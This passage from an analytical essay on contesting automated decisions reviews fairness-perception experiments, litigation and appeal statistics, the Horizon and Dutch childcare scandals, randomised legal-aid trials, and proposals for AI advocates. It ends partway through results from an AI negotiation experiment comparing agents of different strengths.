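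*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. Its 267 online participants read about a bank that refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked the system's low-confidence decisions, and whether Kim could appeal. The explanation gave each factor's weight and changes that would have led to approval.

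Explanations improved people's opinions of the information Kim had received, and a right to appeal improved their opinions of the procedure. The employee's checks had no detectable effect. Opinions of the procedure predicted how fair people found the whole decision better than opinions of the information did, with regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27 respectively. Taken alone, these figures suggest that a fair procedure matters more than information.

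The effect of the appeal is less impressive in detail. It came mainly through one question, about whether Kim could get a decision corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal existed. On a scale from −3 to 3, people still gave negative ratings to Kim's voice in the process and influence over the result:

| What Kim could do | Voice | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
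| Object and add information, for the same system to reconsider | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a new human reviewer for a fresh decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An explanation did not make the right to appeal seem more valuable either. This weighs against the argument, which the Court of Justice accepted in the Austrian phone contract case, that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. But participants only read that Kim could appeal. They did not have to write the objection, which is when reasons become useful.

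This may also help explain why the results differ from those of Vaccaro and colleagues, whose participants did write appeals. People may like being promised an appeal more than they like making one. The two experiments also differed in subject and in what they measured, so comparing them cannot settle whether this is the reason.

People appealing an automated decision generally prefer a human reviewer to an automated one. In 2022 Henrietta Lyons and her co-authors compared kinds of review only with one another, so, as Yurrita and colleagues point out, their study cannot show whether having an appeal is better than having none. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer human review because they want control over the process and think a human is easier to influence. In their online study,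 people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review.

This resembles Thibaut and Walker's account of process control, but it is not clearly a reason to use human reviewers. If the applicant can sway a reviewer, the bank can too, and it has more material to do so. The preference for humans also does not always extend to the original decision. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on consumers' attitudes, reports that consumers often prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker.

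More recent work examines why human involvement reassures people. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people and then surveyed 223. They varied who made the decision, the type of model and the source of its data. Only who made the decision changed how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was, and it affected fairness ratings through perceived ability and honesty. Someone who checks only the uncertain cases, like the bank employee in Kim's case, may not seem to add much ability or honesty. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, concludes that human intervention makes decisions seem fairer, but that it should mean more than having a person make the final decision.

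### What people ask for

To find out which safeguards people would choose themselves, rather than how they rate ones researchers have chosen, Yurrita and colleagues showed each of the 21 people in the Amsterdam holiday-let study a mock letter from the city where they rented out a home. The Amsterdam version warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. Participants then received a sheet about the system that listed the details that had raised their risk score. The street code (+3.87) and an anonymous report (+2.5) added the most.

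All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of weights did not explain this. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it," one complained. They were trying to work out which of three situations they were in. If they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning once they saw the evidence. If they had a licence, they could produce it. If they had never let the property, they would have to prove a negative, and only this possibility led some of them to question the system itself. Their requests depended on what they thought had gone wrong, and they did not seek everything the city knew.

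The information people wanted also depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those with some technical background wanted to know about the data so they could ask about bias and privacy. Only people with experience of fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development, and they could name the objections they would base on those details. So a survey of what people want to know will probably understate what could help them. Someone who cannot use a model's weights has little reason to ask for them, although an adviser might find the error in them.

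The participants' preferred contact channel varied with the stakes, the complexity of the case and their command of the language, but they all wanted contact to take little effort. Many liked the idea of diagrams or short videos, and one suggested starting with a picture of the case and leaving the full detail to the end.

They were more definite about the help they wanted. They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many thought this person should understand AI. Many also wanted a third party with legal and technical knowledge to mediate between them and the city. One asked for "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system", which would give equal information to the adviser rather than the affected person. Others would have worked with people who had received the same letter, because they thought a group could compare cases and spot a recurring error,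 while one person complaining about the algorithm would get nowhere.

Several interviewees objected to having to do any of this. They thought correcting the system's mistakes was the city's job, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false alarm. Most of the 21 had professional training, including five in computer science and four in law, so people without such training may need more help than these interviews suggest.

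### Feeling fairly treated and finding the mistake

Nothing so far shows whether people object to the decisions that are wrong. In an invented example, a bank refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and can send one of three letters.

| Letter | Objections from the 20 wrongly refused | Objections from the 80 rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Warm letter with no evidence | 5 | 20 | 25 |
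| Letter enclosing the applicant's own data | 16 | 16 | 32 |

A bank that judged its letters by the number of complaints would choose the warm one, which halves both the complaints and the number of mistakes that come to light. With the third letter, half of the objections are sound, compared with one in five for the other two. Fairness ratings also fail to show whether mistakes come to light. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticised most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves, and argued that researchers should judge them in relation to the right to contest.

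Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure whether people notice errors. Their participants use a system's advice to judge something else, so they are more like reviewers, or people preparing a complaint, than refused applicants.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in a study of decision support did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption. In 2018, Binns and colleagues found that people in their trial runs ignored the explanations until the researchers put them in dialogue boxes. Weak effects in this literature may therefore mean that people skipped the explanations, not that the explanations were useless to those who read them.

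People who do read explanations are not very good at telling sound ones from unsound ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people judged whether claims were true with an AI system's help. Some saw written explanations of its verdicts, some saw explanations of its uncertainty, and others saw neither. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. But participants reported using the explanations only slightly more often when the system was right (55.5 per cent of the time) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent). These figures do not measure how often people were misled, because a person can also use an explanation to reject an answer. One participant described spotting errors in the system's logic that way. The figures do suggest that finding an explanation helpful is a poor sign that the answer is correct.

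The way an AI system presents its help can affect people's decisions. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a language model that helped people report illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. One version gave conventional explanations of the model's reasoning. Another used "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against each option instead of arguing for one. People who used evaluative AI made more accurate decisions and coped better when the model was wrong. When the model was right, they were slower, taking a median of just under four minutes compared with about three minutes and 24 seconds for people given conventional explanations.

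Independent coders, however, did not reliably rate their written reasons above those of people who reported content in the ordinary way. Recognising a mistake and arguing persuasively about it are separate skills, and someone appealing against a refusal needs both. An applicant who reaches the right conclusion with a model's help may still send the bank a weak letter.

Explanations can also affect the reviewer who reads that letter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without expertise made parole decisions with and without a system's help, and explanations about fairness made their decisions fairer. But a reviewer who treats men and women more equally may still accept a score that is wrong about an individual applicant.

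### What an invented case leaves out

Someone who reads about Kim knows only what the researchers wrote, whereas the car-loan applicant knows that she repaid her debt two years ago and would recognise the false entry as soon as she saw it. These studies therefore cannot measure how well people use such personal knowledge, which is the strongest evidence they are likely to have, and may underrate the value of showing people their own data.

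The participants also had nothing to lose. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their cases lacked the consequences of a real decision and any chance to ask for a human review or appeal. Using a character such as Kim was a deliberate way to keep the pleasure or disappointment of a personal result out of the ratings. But a personal result was the largest influence that Wang and colleagues found, and a refused borrower cannot set hers aside. She may value an appeal more than the participants who read about Kim did because she needs the money, or less because she has already stopped trusting the bank.

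A questionnaire measures whether people approve of a right without requiring them to use it. The typical participant in Kim's case finished in under eight minutes, while a real challenge can mean finding documents, waiting on the phone and worrying for months about the result. People who would abandon a real challenge within weeks still count as supporters of the appeal process.

The samples in these studies largely leave out people who struggle with official letters or have no internet access, although they may have the most trouble contesting a decision. All of Kim's participants were highly proficient in English and 60 per cent had a degree. Binns and colleagues recruited their laboratory participants in a prosperous university city. In Kim's study, explanations seemed to matter most to people who knew little about AI, but this result came only from an exploratory analysis.

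The Mechanical Turk experiment avoided some of these problems because the workers thought the decision was real and about them. A similar set-up could directly test courtesy against evidence, which the lottery-ticket experiments did not do. Researchers could plant errors in some workers' records and pay those workers for each one they get corrected.

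## What happens when people appeal or sue

Records of real disputes include things that experiments leave out, such as legal bills, months of waiting and opponents who withhold documents. The broadest collection comes from Stewart, who also proposed the right to test a system. It covers 168 lawsuits, regulatory actions and formal complaints from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part. About four fifths are American.

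Stewart graded each case by what the challengers learned about the system. They had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had partial access if they had outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data, such as rejection rates by age. They had no access if the system stayed opaque throughout. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment for the challengers, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Another 48 cases were unfinished, which left 120.

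| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Challengers with any access to information won 101 of 109 cases, and those without won 1 of 11. The one win without access came in California, where an agency had locked large numbers of people out of unemployment benefits over suspected fraud. The agency backed down after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

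Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations gave, counting them as detailed only if they listed specific factors with weights, thresholds or similar figures. Among challengers with access to the evidence, 34 of 36 won after a detailed explanation, 34 of 37 after a partial one and 33 of 35 after none. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Stewart infers that the explanation matters far less than whether people can check it.

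### Checking the count

Stewart accepts that these figures can't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and people often drop a case when the documents reveal nothing wrong. In American courts, a plaintiff normally gets the other side's documents only after a judge has refused to dismiss the claim, so plaintiffs with access usually have claims that a judge has already found plausible.

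The grading adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if their claim was general. People with specific claims tend to win anyway, so this rule would produce some link between access and winning even if access made no difference. Stewart did all the coding alone, then graded 50 cases again two weeks later and gave the same grade for access in 47. That is good evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, because someone who misreads a case will probably misread it the same way two weeks later.

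The definition of success is also broad. A company may pay $50,000 to avoid a larger legal bill, which doesn't show that its decision was wrong. Some of the successes didn't come from challenges by affected people, such as a regulator's action against DoNotPay for false claims about its "robot lawyer" and Amazon's decision to scrap its own hiring tool after an internal audit.

The totals also vary. Stewart's main table gives 101 of 109 with access and 1 of 11 without, while the table on explanations gives 101 of 108 and 1 of 13. The individual cases in the appendix add up to 94 of 101 and 1 of 14. The text names three challenges that failed despite access, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but the appendix lists all three as having had no access. These inconsistencies barely change the gap between the groups, but they make the individual grades hard to trust.

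Stewart also seems to misclassify two cases from earlier sections. The survey lists SyRI as a case of full access, although the judges in The Hague never saw the model and ruled against the government largely for that reason. It also lists the Austrian phone customer CK as having had full access, although the Court of Justice did not require the company to disclose its formula. The survey omits the Houston teachers, who got a favourable settlement because nobody could check their scores. An organisation can therefore lose a case by withholding evidence, if the court is willing to hold that against it.

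The six cases that failed despite full access matter most to Stewart's argument. In all six, the plaintiffs sued online platforms over harm they linked to content or contacts there. Stewart writes that the courts examined the algorithms in detail but still rejected the claims because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. On this account, a challenger who has the evidence may still lose because of the law.

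All six cases ended on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Some judges discussed recommendation algorithms at length, but they relied on the plaintiffs' descriptions, before the platforms had to hand over their records. Section 230 did not decide every case. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* the Supreme Court relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism law, and in *Gonzalez v. Google* it declined to rule on Section 230.

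If these six cases move to the group without access, the appendix gives 94 successes in 95 cases with access and 1 in 20 without. The increase in the gap does not reflect an effect of access, because these plaintiffs lost on legal grounds before they could get the evidence.

The finding about explanations is also weak because almost everyone with access won and almost everyone without it lost, which left hardly any room for an explanation to make a difference. Explanations probably matter most before a lawsuit. The survey omits anyone who decided not to sue after learning from a refusal letter that the bank was right, or who spotted a false entry and got it corrected with a phone call.

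Stewart's cases still suggest that people who win usually have some evidence of how the system behaved. They give little support to the idea that challengers need equal information, since those with partial access did at least as well as those with full access.

### Denied health insurance claims

Very few refusals end in a lawsuit. Some of the best recent figures on ordinary appeals come from *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. They cover American health insurance plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. They include only claims made after treatment and don't separate automated denials from those made by staff.

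Insurers denied about 85 million, or 19 per cent, of the claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 3 in every 1,000. The insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials (63 per cent, although KFF gives the figure as 66 per cent) and reversed the rest, a little over a third.

The success rate of appeals does not show that a third of all denials are wrong, because it covers only the denials that people contested. Plaintiffs in a class action against UnitedHealth make a similar inference. They allege that a tool for predicting how much care elderly patients need has a 90 per cent error rate, because patients who appeal win about nine times out of ten.

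The flaw is easiest to see in a formula. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of the other denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one was right to fail, then

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

For the HealthCare.gov plans, a is 0.003 and r is about 0.37, so appealed denials that were overturned make up only about 0.1 per cent of all denials. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on u, the error rate among denials that were not appealed, and nobody has measured u. The overall rate would be 0.1 per cent if none of those denials were wrong, and 37 per cent, or about 31 million claims, if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

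People with strong evidence and a large bill have the most reason to appeal, so u may be lower than r. But people who are very ill, or don't know their rights, may leave a clear mistake unchallenged. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of people with marketplace plans knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer. To estimate u, a regulator could have independent reviewers decide a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

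An overturned denial isn't always a mistake, because the insurer may have been right to refuse the claim on the documents it had and right to pay once the doctor sent a missing form. An upheld denial doesn't prove that the insurer was right, because the insurer judges the appeal itself. Patients took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer, about 4 per cent of the denials that insurers upheld. Too few insurers reported the results for KFF to calculate a success rate.

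The public learns little about why insurers deny claims. Of the reasons insurers reported for in-network denials, 36 per cent fell under "other" and 25 per cent were administrative. Only 5 per cent concerned medical necessity, the question a patient and her doctor are best placed to argue about.

### When a platform keeps the evidence

Users of online platforms in the EU have appealed in far greater numbers, probably because an appeal can take only a few clicks. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. The cautions about the insurers' rate apply to this one too.

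The Act also lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user chooses the body and currently pays no fee, while the platform pays one whatever the result. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

When Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, can't see the disputed content, it asks the platform for it and waits 30 days, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). If nothing arrives, it may decide for the user by default, though for posts that a platform refused to remove, it can sometimes follow the user's link and judge the post itself. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions, and 72 per cent of them were defaults.

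| Dispute | Defaults for the user | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post that the platform left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Users won 88 per cent of the decisions, counting defaults, and 59 per cent of those where the centre saw the content. Even the lower figure is a poor measure of how often platforms get decisions wrong. Most of the reviewed disputes came from people who wanted somebody else's post removed, and campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of them, often to document a problem they already suspected. Platforms also influenced which cases the centre could review, because they supplied content in only some.

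The default rule is a form of burden shifting, which can be a serious threat in court. Here, however, the platform may ignore a decision against it, and a user with a suspended account often wins without getting the account back. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears from frustrated users every week, and it still gets no consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, does track whether platforms follow its recommendations. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final handling matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and under 7 per cent against Meta. In disputes over restricted content that User Rights expected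 to see, it based 66 per cent of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

Platforms give various reasons for sending nothing. Some tell the centre that they can't find the content. YouTube argued that it couldn't share users' data because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to The Sun Malaysia, but it later signed a data-sharing agreement and began sending material. A user can't tell whether such a reason is genuine.

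Both sides also have money at stake. Two of the people who produced the User Rights figures work for User Rights, which depends on platforms' fees. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), from a partnership of platforms, argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the fees reward quantity over quality. A body that charges users loses them to one that doesn't, so none of the eleven bodies now charges them.

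Sullivan and colleagues rightly point out that the research behind the EU's system tested different rules. In a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate. In the game, the result bound the platform, and complainants paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won. The EU made the decisions non-binding, and competition removed the fee, so the experiment can't predict how well the present system works.

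The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in 2026, lists exchanging case information and carrying out decisions among five problem areas. On 30 November the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the company has four months to make it simpler to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. That should help people start a challenge, but easier forms won't supply the missing content in a dispute over a suspended account.

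### Post Office branches and childcare benefits

One of the worst scandals involving an official computer system happened in Britain, where self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting program from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster and often brought the prosecution itself. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them after prosecutions by the Post Office.

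English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which defendants could not see. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, had repeatedly asked for records from the Post Office's Horizon system and received little of what she wanted. The Post Office also told many people who reported shortfalls that nobody else was having trouble, so they did not know of similar cases either.

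In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had known of bugs and not disclosed them. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of the advice until 2020. By then about 550 subpostmasters had sued together and obtained the error records, and in 2019 a High Court judge had found that bugs caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for in effect making defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

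Stewart counts the two main Horizon judgments of 2019 as successes with full access, but does not include the hundreds of prosecutions in which the defendants lacked that access. Whether Horizon supports the survey's pattern or outweighs it depends on which proceedings one counts.

The Dutch tax authority paid part of parents' childcare costs and pursued those it suspected of fraud or error. It used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and it treated dual and foreign nationality as a risk factor. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) cites this as an example of discriminatory design.

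The rule that ruined many families applied after the model had flagged them. A parent who could not show that she had paid all of her own share had to repay the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80 per cent, and the parent can prove that she paid only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule she would keep 80 per cent of the €9,800 she can account for and repay €160, but under the Dutch rule she had to repay the full €8,000.

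Parents could object and then appeal to a court, and many did. But the Raad van State, the same court that had told officials to make their nitrogen software transparent in 2017, held that the law did not allow a milder result. It changed its position only in October 2019, after years of rulings against parents, and later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed lawmakers, officials and judges, and the government resigned in January 2021.

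The subpostmasters mainly lacked information, while the parents mainly lacked a court that would question the rule. A subpostmaster given Fujitsu's error records would have had a defence, as the 2019 trial showed. A parent given her whole tax file, including her risk score, would still have owed €8,000. As in the invented case of Capone, showing that officials had picked her out unfairly would not have cancelled the debt.

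The division isn't perfect. Parents often couldn't find out which document was missing, the tax authority left relevant papers out of court files, and when some parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out much of the text. English criminal procedure already required prosecutors to disclose evidence that might help the accused. That duty did little to help Misra because no one independent enforced it. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once, and the courts largely took its word about its own system.

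### Who brings challenges, and how organisations respond

In both countries, people got further together than alone. Pi and colleagues studied 43 public disputes over AI and similar systems, found through news reports, earlier research and a database of AI incidents. Affected people usually complained or sued after a loss. Public-interest groups backed them or acted for whole populations, for instance by coordinating lawsuits. Unions and employees often objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators sometimes joined the challengers when a gap in the law or a foreign company's location limited the regulators' own power.

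Pi and colleagues identified six ways in which organisations resisted.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said that it only supplied hiring software and that employers made the decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people's care hours had risen, when nearly half had lost a substantial amount |
| Limit who can complain, or where | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its internal process before suing |
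| Defend the system | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false face match led to a pregnant woman's arrest |
| Keep the details secret | UnitedHealth tried to limit what it had to disclose about its care-prediction tool |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against fines while continuing the practice |

Courts rejected several of these arguments, including Workday's, but the challengers still had to spend time and money answering them. Some of the arguments may be justified. A company can be right that its client made the decision, and poor police work can turn a bad match into a wrongful arrest.

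The study can't show how common each response is, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing to their categories. Quiet complaints also rarely reach the press. Several of the disputes, including those in Arkansas and Idaho and the Dutch benefits scandal, also appear in Stewart's survey, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, the responsible organisation was easy to identify and another way to make the decision was available. In the dispute over English exam grades, for example, the authorities could go back to teachers' assessments within days. Evidence mattered most early on, when challengers had to show who had caused the harm. After they won, their main problem was enforcement. European regulators had little trouble establishing what the face-recognition company Clearview AI had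 done, but it has largely avoided paying their fines because it has no office or assets in the EU.

In the Idaho care-budget case, the claimants won once they had obtained the state's formula, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace it. According to Pi and colleagues, the state had still not fully done so in 2026.

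## AI advocates for the weaker party

The Idaho claimants had lawyers, and experts who could analyze the state's formula. Few people would pay for that to contest one refused car loan. An AI advocate costs very little to run, so it might prepare even a case that small. How much it could affect the outcome depends partly on how much difference a human representative makes, which researchers have measured by assigning representatives at random.

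### Trials of human legal help

Assigning lawyers at random matters because lawyers pick their clients, and determined people are more likely to find a lawyer. People with lawyers might therefore win more often even if the lawyers had no effect. Greiner and Pattanayak (*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, 2012) reviewed dozens of studies of legal representation in American civil cases and found only two they could trust, both randomised.

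One of the two experiments took place in Manhattan's housing court in 1993 and 1994. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) describes how staff approached poor tenants who were queuing to answer a landlord's claim for unpaid rent. If a lawyer thought legal help could benefit a tenant, an assistant opened a numbered envelope that sent the tenant either to the volunteer lawyers' programme or back to their place in the queue. Each group had 134 tenants. Nearly all landlords in this court had lawyers, while one earlier survey found that 12 per cent of tenants had one.

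The court gave judgment against 52 per cent of the tenants sent back to the queue and 32 per cent of those in the programme. Having a lawyer probably made a bigger difference than this 20-point gap, because only 75 of the 134 tenants in the programme got one. If the programme did nothing for the other 59, having a lawyer had an effect of about 38 points, which is the gap divided by the difference in the share of tenants with lawyers (56 per cent of those in the programme against 4 per cent of those sent back to the queue).

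Part of this effect had little to do with legal argument. In the group without help, 28 per cent of tenants defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16 per cent in the programme. Tenants who don't turn up usually lose, so getting them to the hearing may explain much of the gap, and a phone reminder could get some of them there. The programme's cases lasted longer, about 111 days against 82, but fewer led to requests after judgment to reopen the case or delay the eviction (13 per cent against 29).

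Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial found a much smaller effect. Students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits, and a random draw decided which of 207 callers received an offer of representation. Of those with an offer, 76 per cent won, compared with 72 per cent of the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The offer also lengthened the average time to a decision from 37 days to 53, so some claimants who would have won anyway waited longer for their money.

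Greiner and Pattanayak suggest three reasons why good representatives might make so little difference. The people who phoned the Bureau may have been unusually capable, the issues may have been simple, or the hearings may already have suited people without lawyers. The last reason is important for designing appeals, because an advocate has less to add when the reviewer investigates. Here the judge held a fresh hearing and asked questions, and in dismissal cases the employer had to prove its side.

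Two trials on eviction in Massachusetts also gave different answers. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared an offer of full representation with referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps whoever comes to court that morning. It found no statistically significant evidence that full representation worked better. In a second trial, which the same researchers published in 2013, about two thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those with limited help. The first trial took place in a specialist housing court and the second in an ordinary district court, which may explain the difference.

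New York City later gave free lawyers to poor tenants on a large scale, one area at a time. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses this roll-out to compare tenants from 2016 to 2019. Those who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession in court, owed less and faced fewer eviction warrants. The study was not randomised, but its results agree with those of the Manhattan trial.

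In all these disputes, the person or their representative could obtain most of the facts. A tenant knows whether the heating works and what she has paid. The Harvard students usually began by copying the benefits agency's case file, which often contained the employer's account of what happened. Nobody has run a comparable trial in which the other side keeps a scoring model secret, so these results show what skill can do when information is already available.

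### Three designs

Proposals for AI advocates differ mainly in who controls the system, which also determines what the system can see.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) would put an AI assistant inside the government agency that makes the decision. It would read the claimant's case record, the benefit criteria and the findings behind the refusal, then write an individual explanation in place of a form letter. In a disability case, it might tell the claimant that her medical evidence did not show that she couldn't do desk work, name the jobs the agency thinks she could do, and describe the evidence she would need on appeal. It would also explain the deadlines and each step of the appeal.

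This design gives the advocate the most information but leaves the claimant with the least control over the advocate. Caputo accepts that an agency could use the assistant to write justifications that discourage appeals, but replies that officials can do the same in their own letters. That is true of any one letter, but a single assistant would write to every claimant, so a slant in its instructions would affect all of them at once. Caputo would also require agencies to keep a public file on each AI system they rely on, recording its purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, changes over time and anything a supplier keeps secret. Claimants could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in that file, and an outside advocate could read it for them.

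Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* for agents that users control and that act only for them. They expect agents run by the large online platforms to favour the platforms. They discuss shopping, search and social media, but the idea carries over to appeals. The loan applicant's agent, running on her own computer or in a private encrypted cloud, could hold her payslips, bank statements and old letters. When the refusal arrived, it would collect the relevant papers, ask the bank for her data, draft the objection and track the deadline. Although it would know her side thoroughly, it would depend on the bank's answers to learn the bank's side.

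Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to obstruct such agents, and they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking them. Appeals can be obstructed in the same way. If the bank accepts objections only through a web form that rejects automated visitors, her agent can write an excellent letter but can't submit it.

The third design already exists, mostly for American health insurance. With services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable, the patient supplies the insurer's denial letter and answers some questions, a language model drafts an appeal, and the patient checks and sends it. The draft improves if the tool also has the terms of the insurance plan and the doctor's notes. These tools work best when the insurer has given a definite reason, such as that a drug is experimental, because the appeal can cite medical studies in response. But insurers on HealthCare.gov attribute more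 than a third of their denials to "other" reasons, which give a drafting tool little to rebut.

### Tests of AI legal help

Most experiments on AI and legal work have used lawyers or law students. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave 127 law students six tasks, some to do without AI, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. o1-preview raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent, depending on the task, and the gains were especially large for drafting a persuasive letter, which is close to what an appeal requires. Students also handed in more invented material when they used o1-preview than when they worked without AI, but not when they used Vincent AI.

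Chien and Kim (2024), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal-aid professionals access to paid AI tools for up to two months. About 90 per cent said the tools made them more productive, and 75 per cent planned to keep using them. A randomly chosen group that also got office hours and examples from colleagues reported better results than the rest. All these results are self-reported, and the study did not measure whether clients won more often.

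People without legal training seem very willing to trust AI advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it. This result measures how convincing the advice was, which may differ from how good it was.

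The best evidence on how well lay people solve problems with a model comes from medicine. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. They often left out details that the model needed. The loan applicant could fail in the same way if she never mentions the debt she repaid because she doesn't know it matters. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

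None of these studies followed a real appeal to its end, so the trials of human lawyers are still the best evidence on whether help changes results. The AI experiments show only that some of the work has become cheap.

### When one side has a better agent

A bank can use an AI advocate too, and it can afford a better one than the applicant can. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what such a gap does in a market. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent for each person then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, with no human involvement until the employees met to exchange the goods.

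The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two, including the one whose deals counted, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know about this difference. The market that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Comparison | Result |
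|---|---|
| Same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other | Opus got $3.64 more on average |
| Opus as seller, across all four markets | $2.68 more for the same item |
| Opus as buyer, across all four markets | $2.45 less for the same item |
| Average price when Opus sold to Haiku | $24.18, against $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus |
| Rated fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

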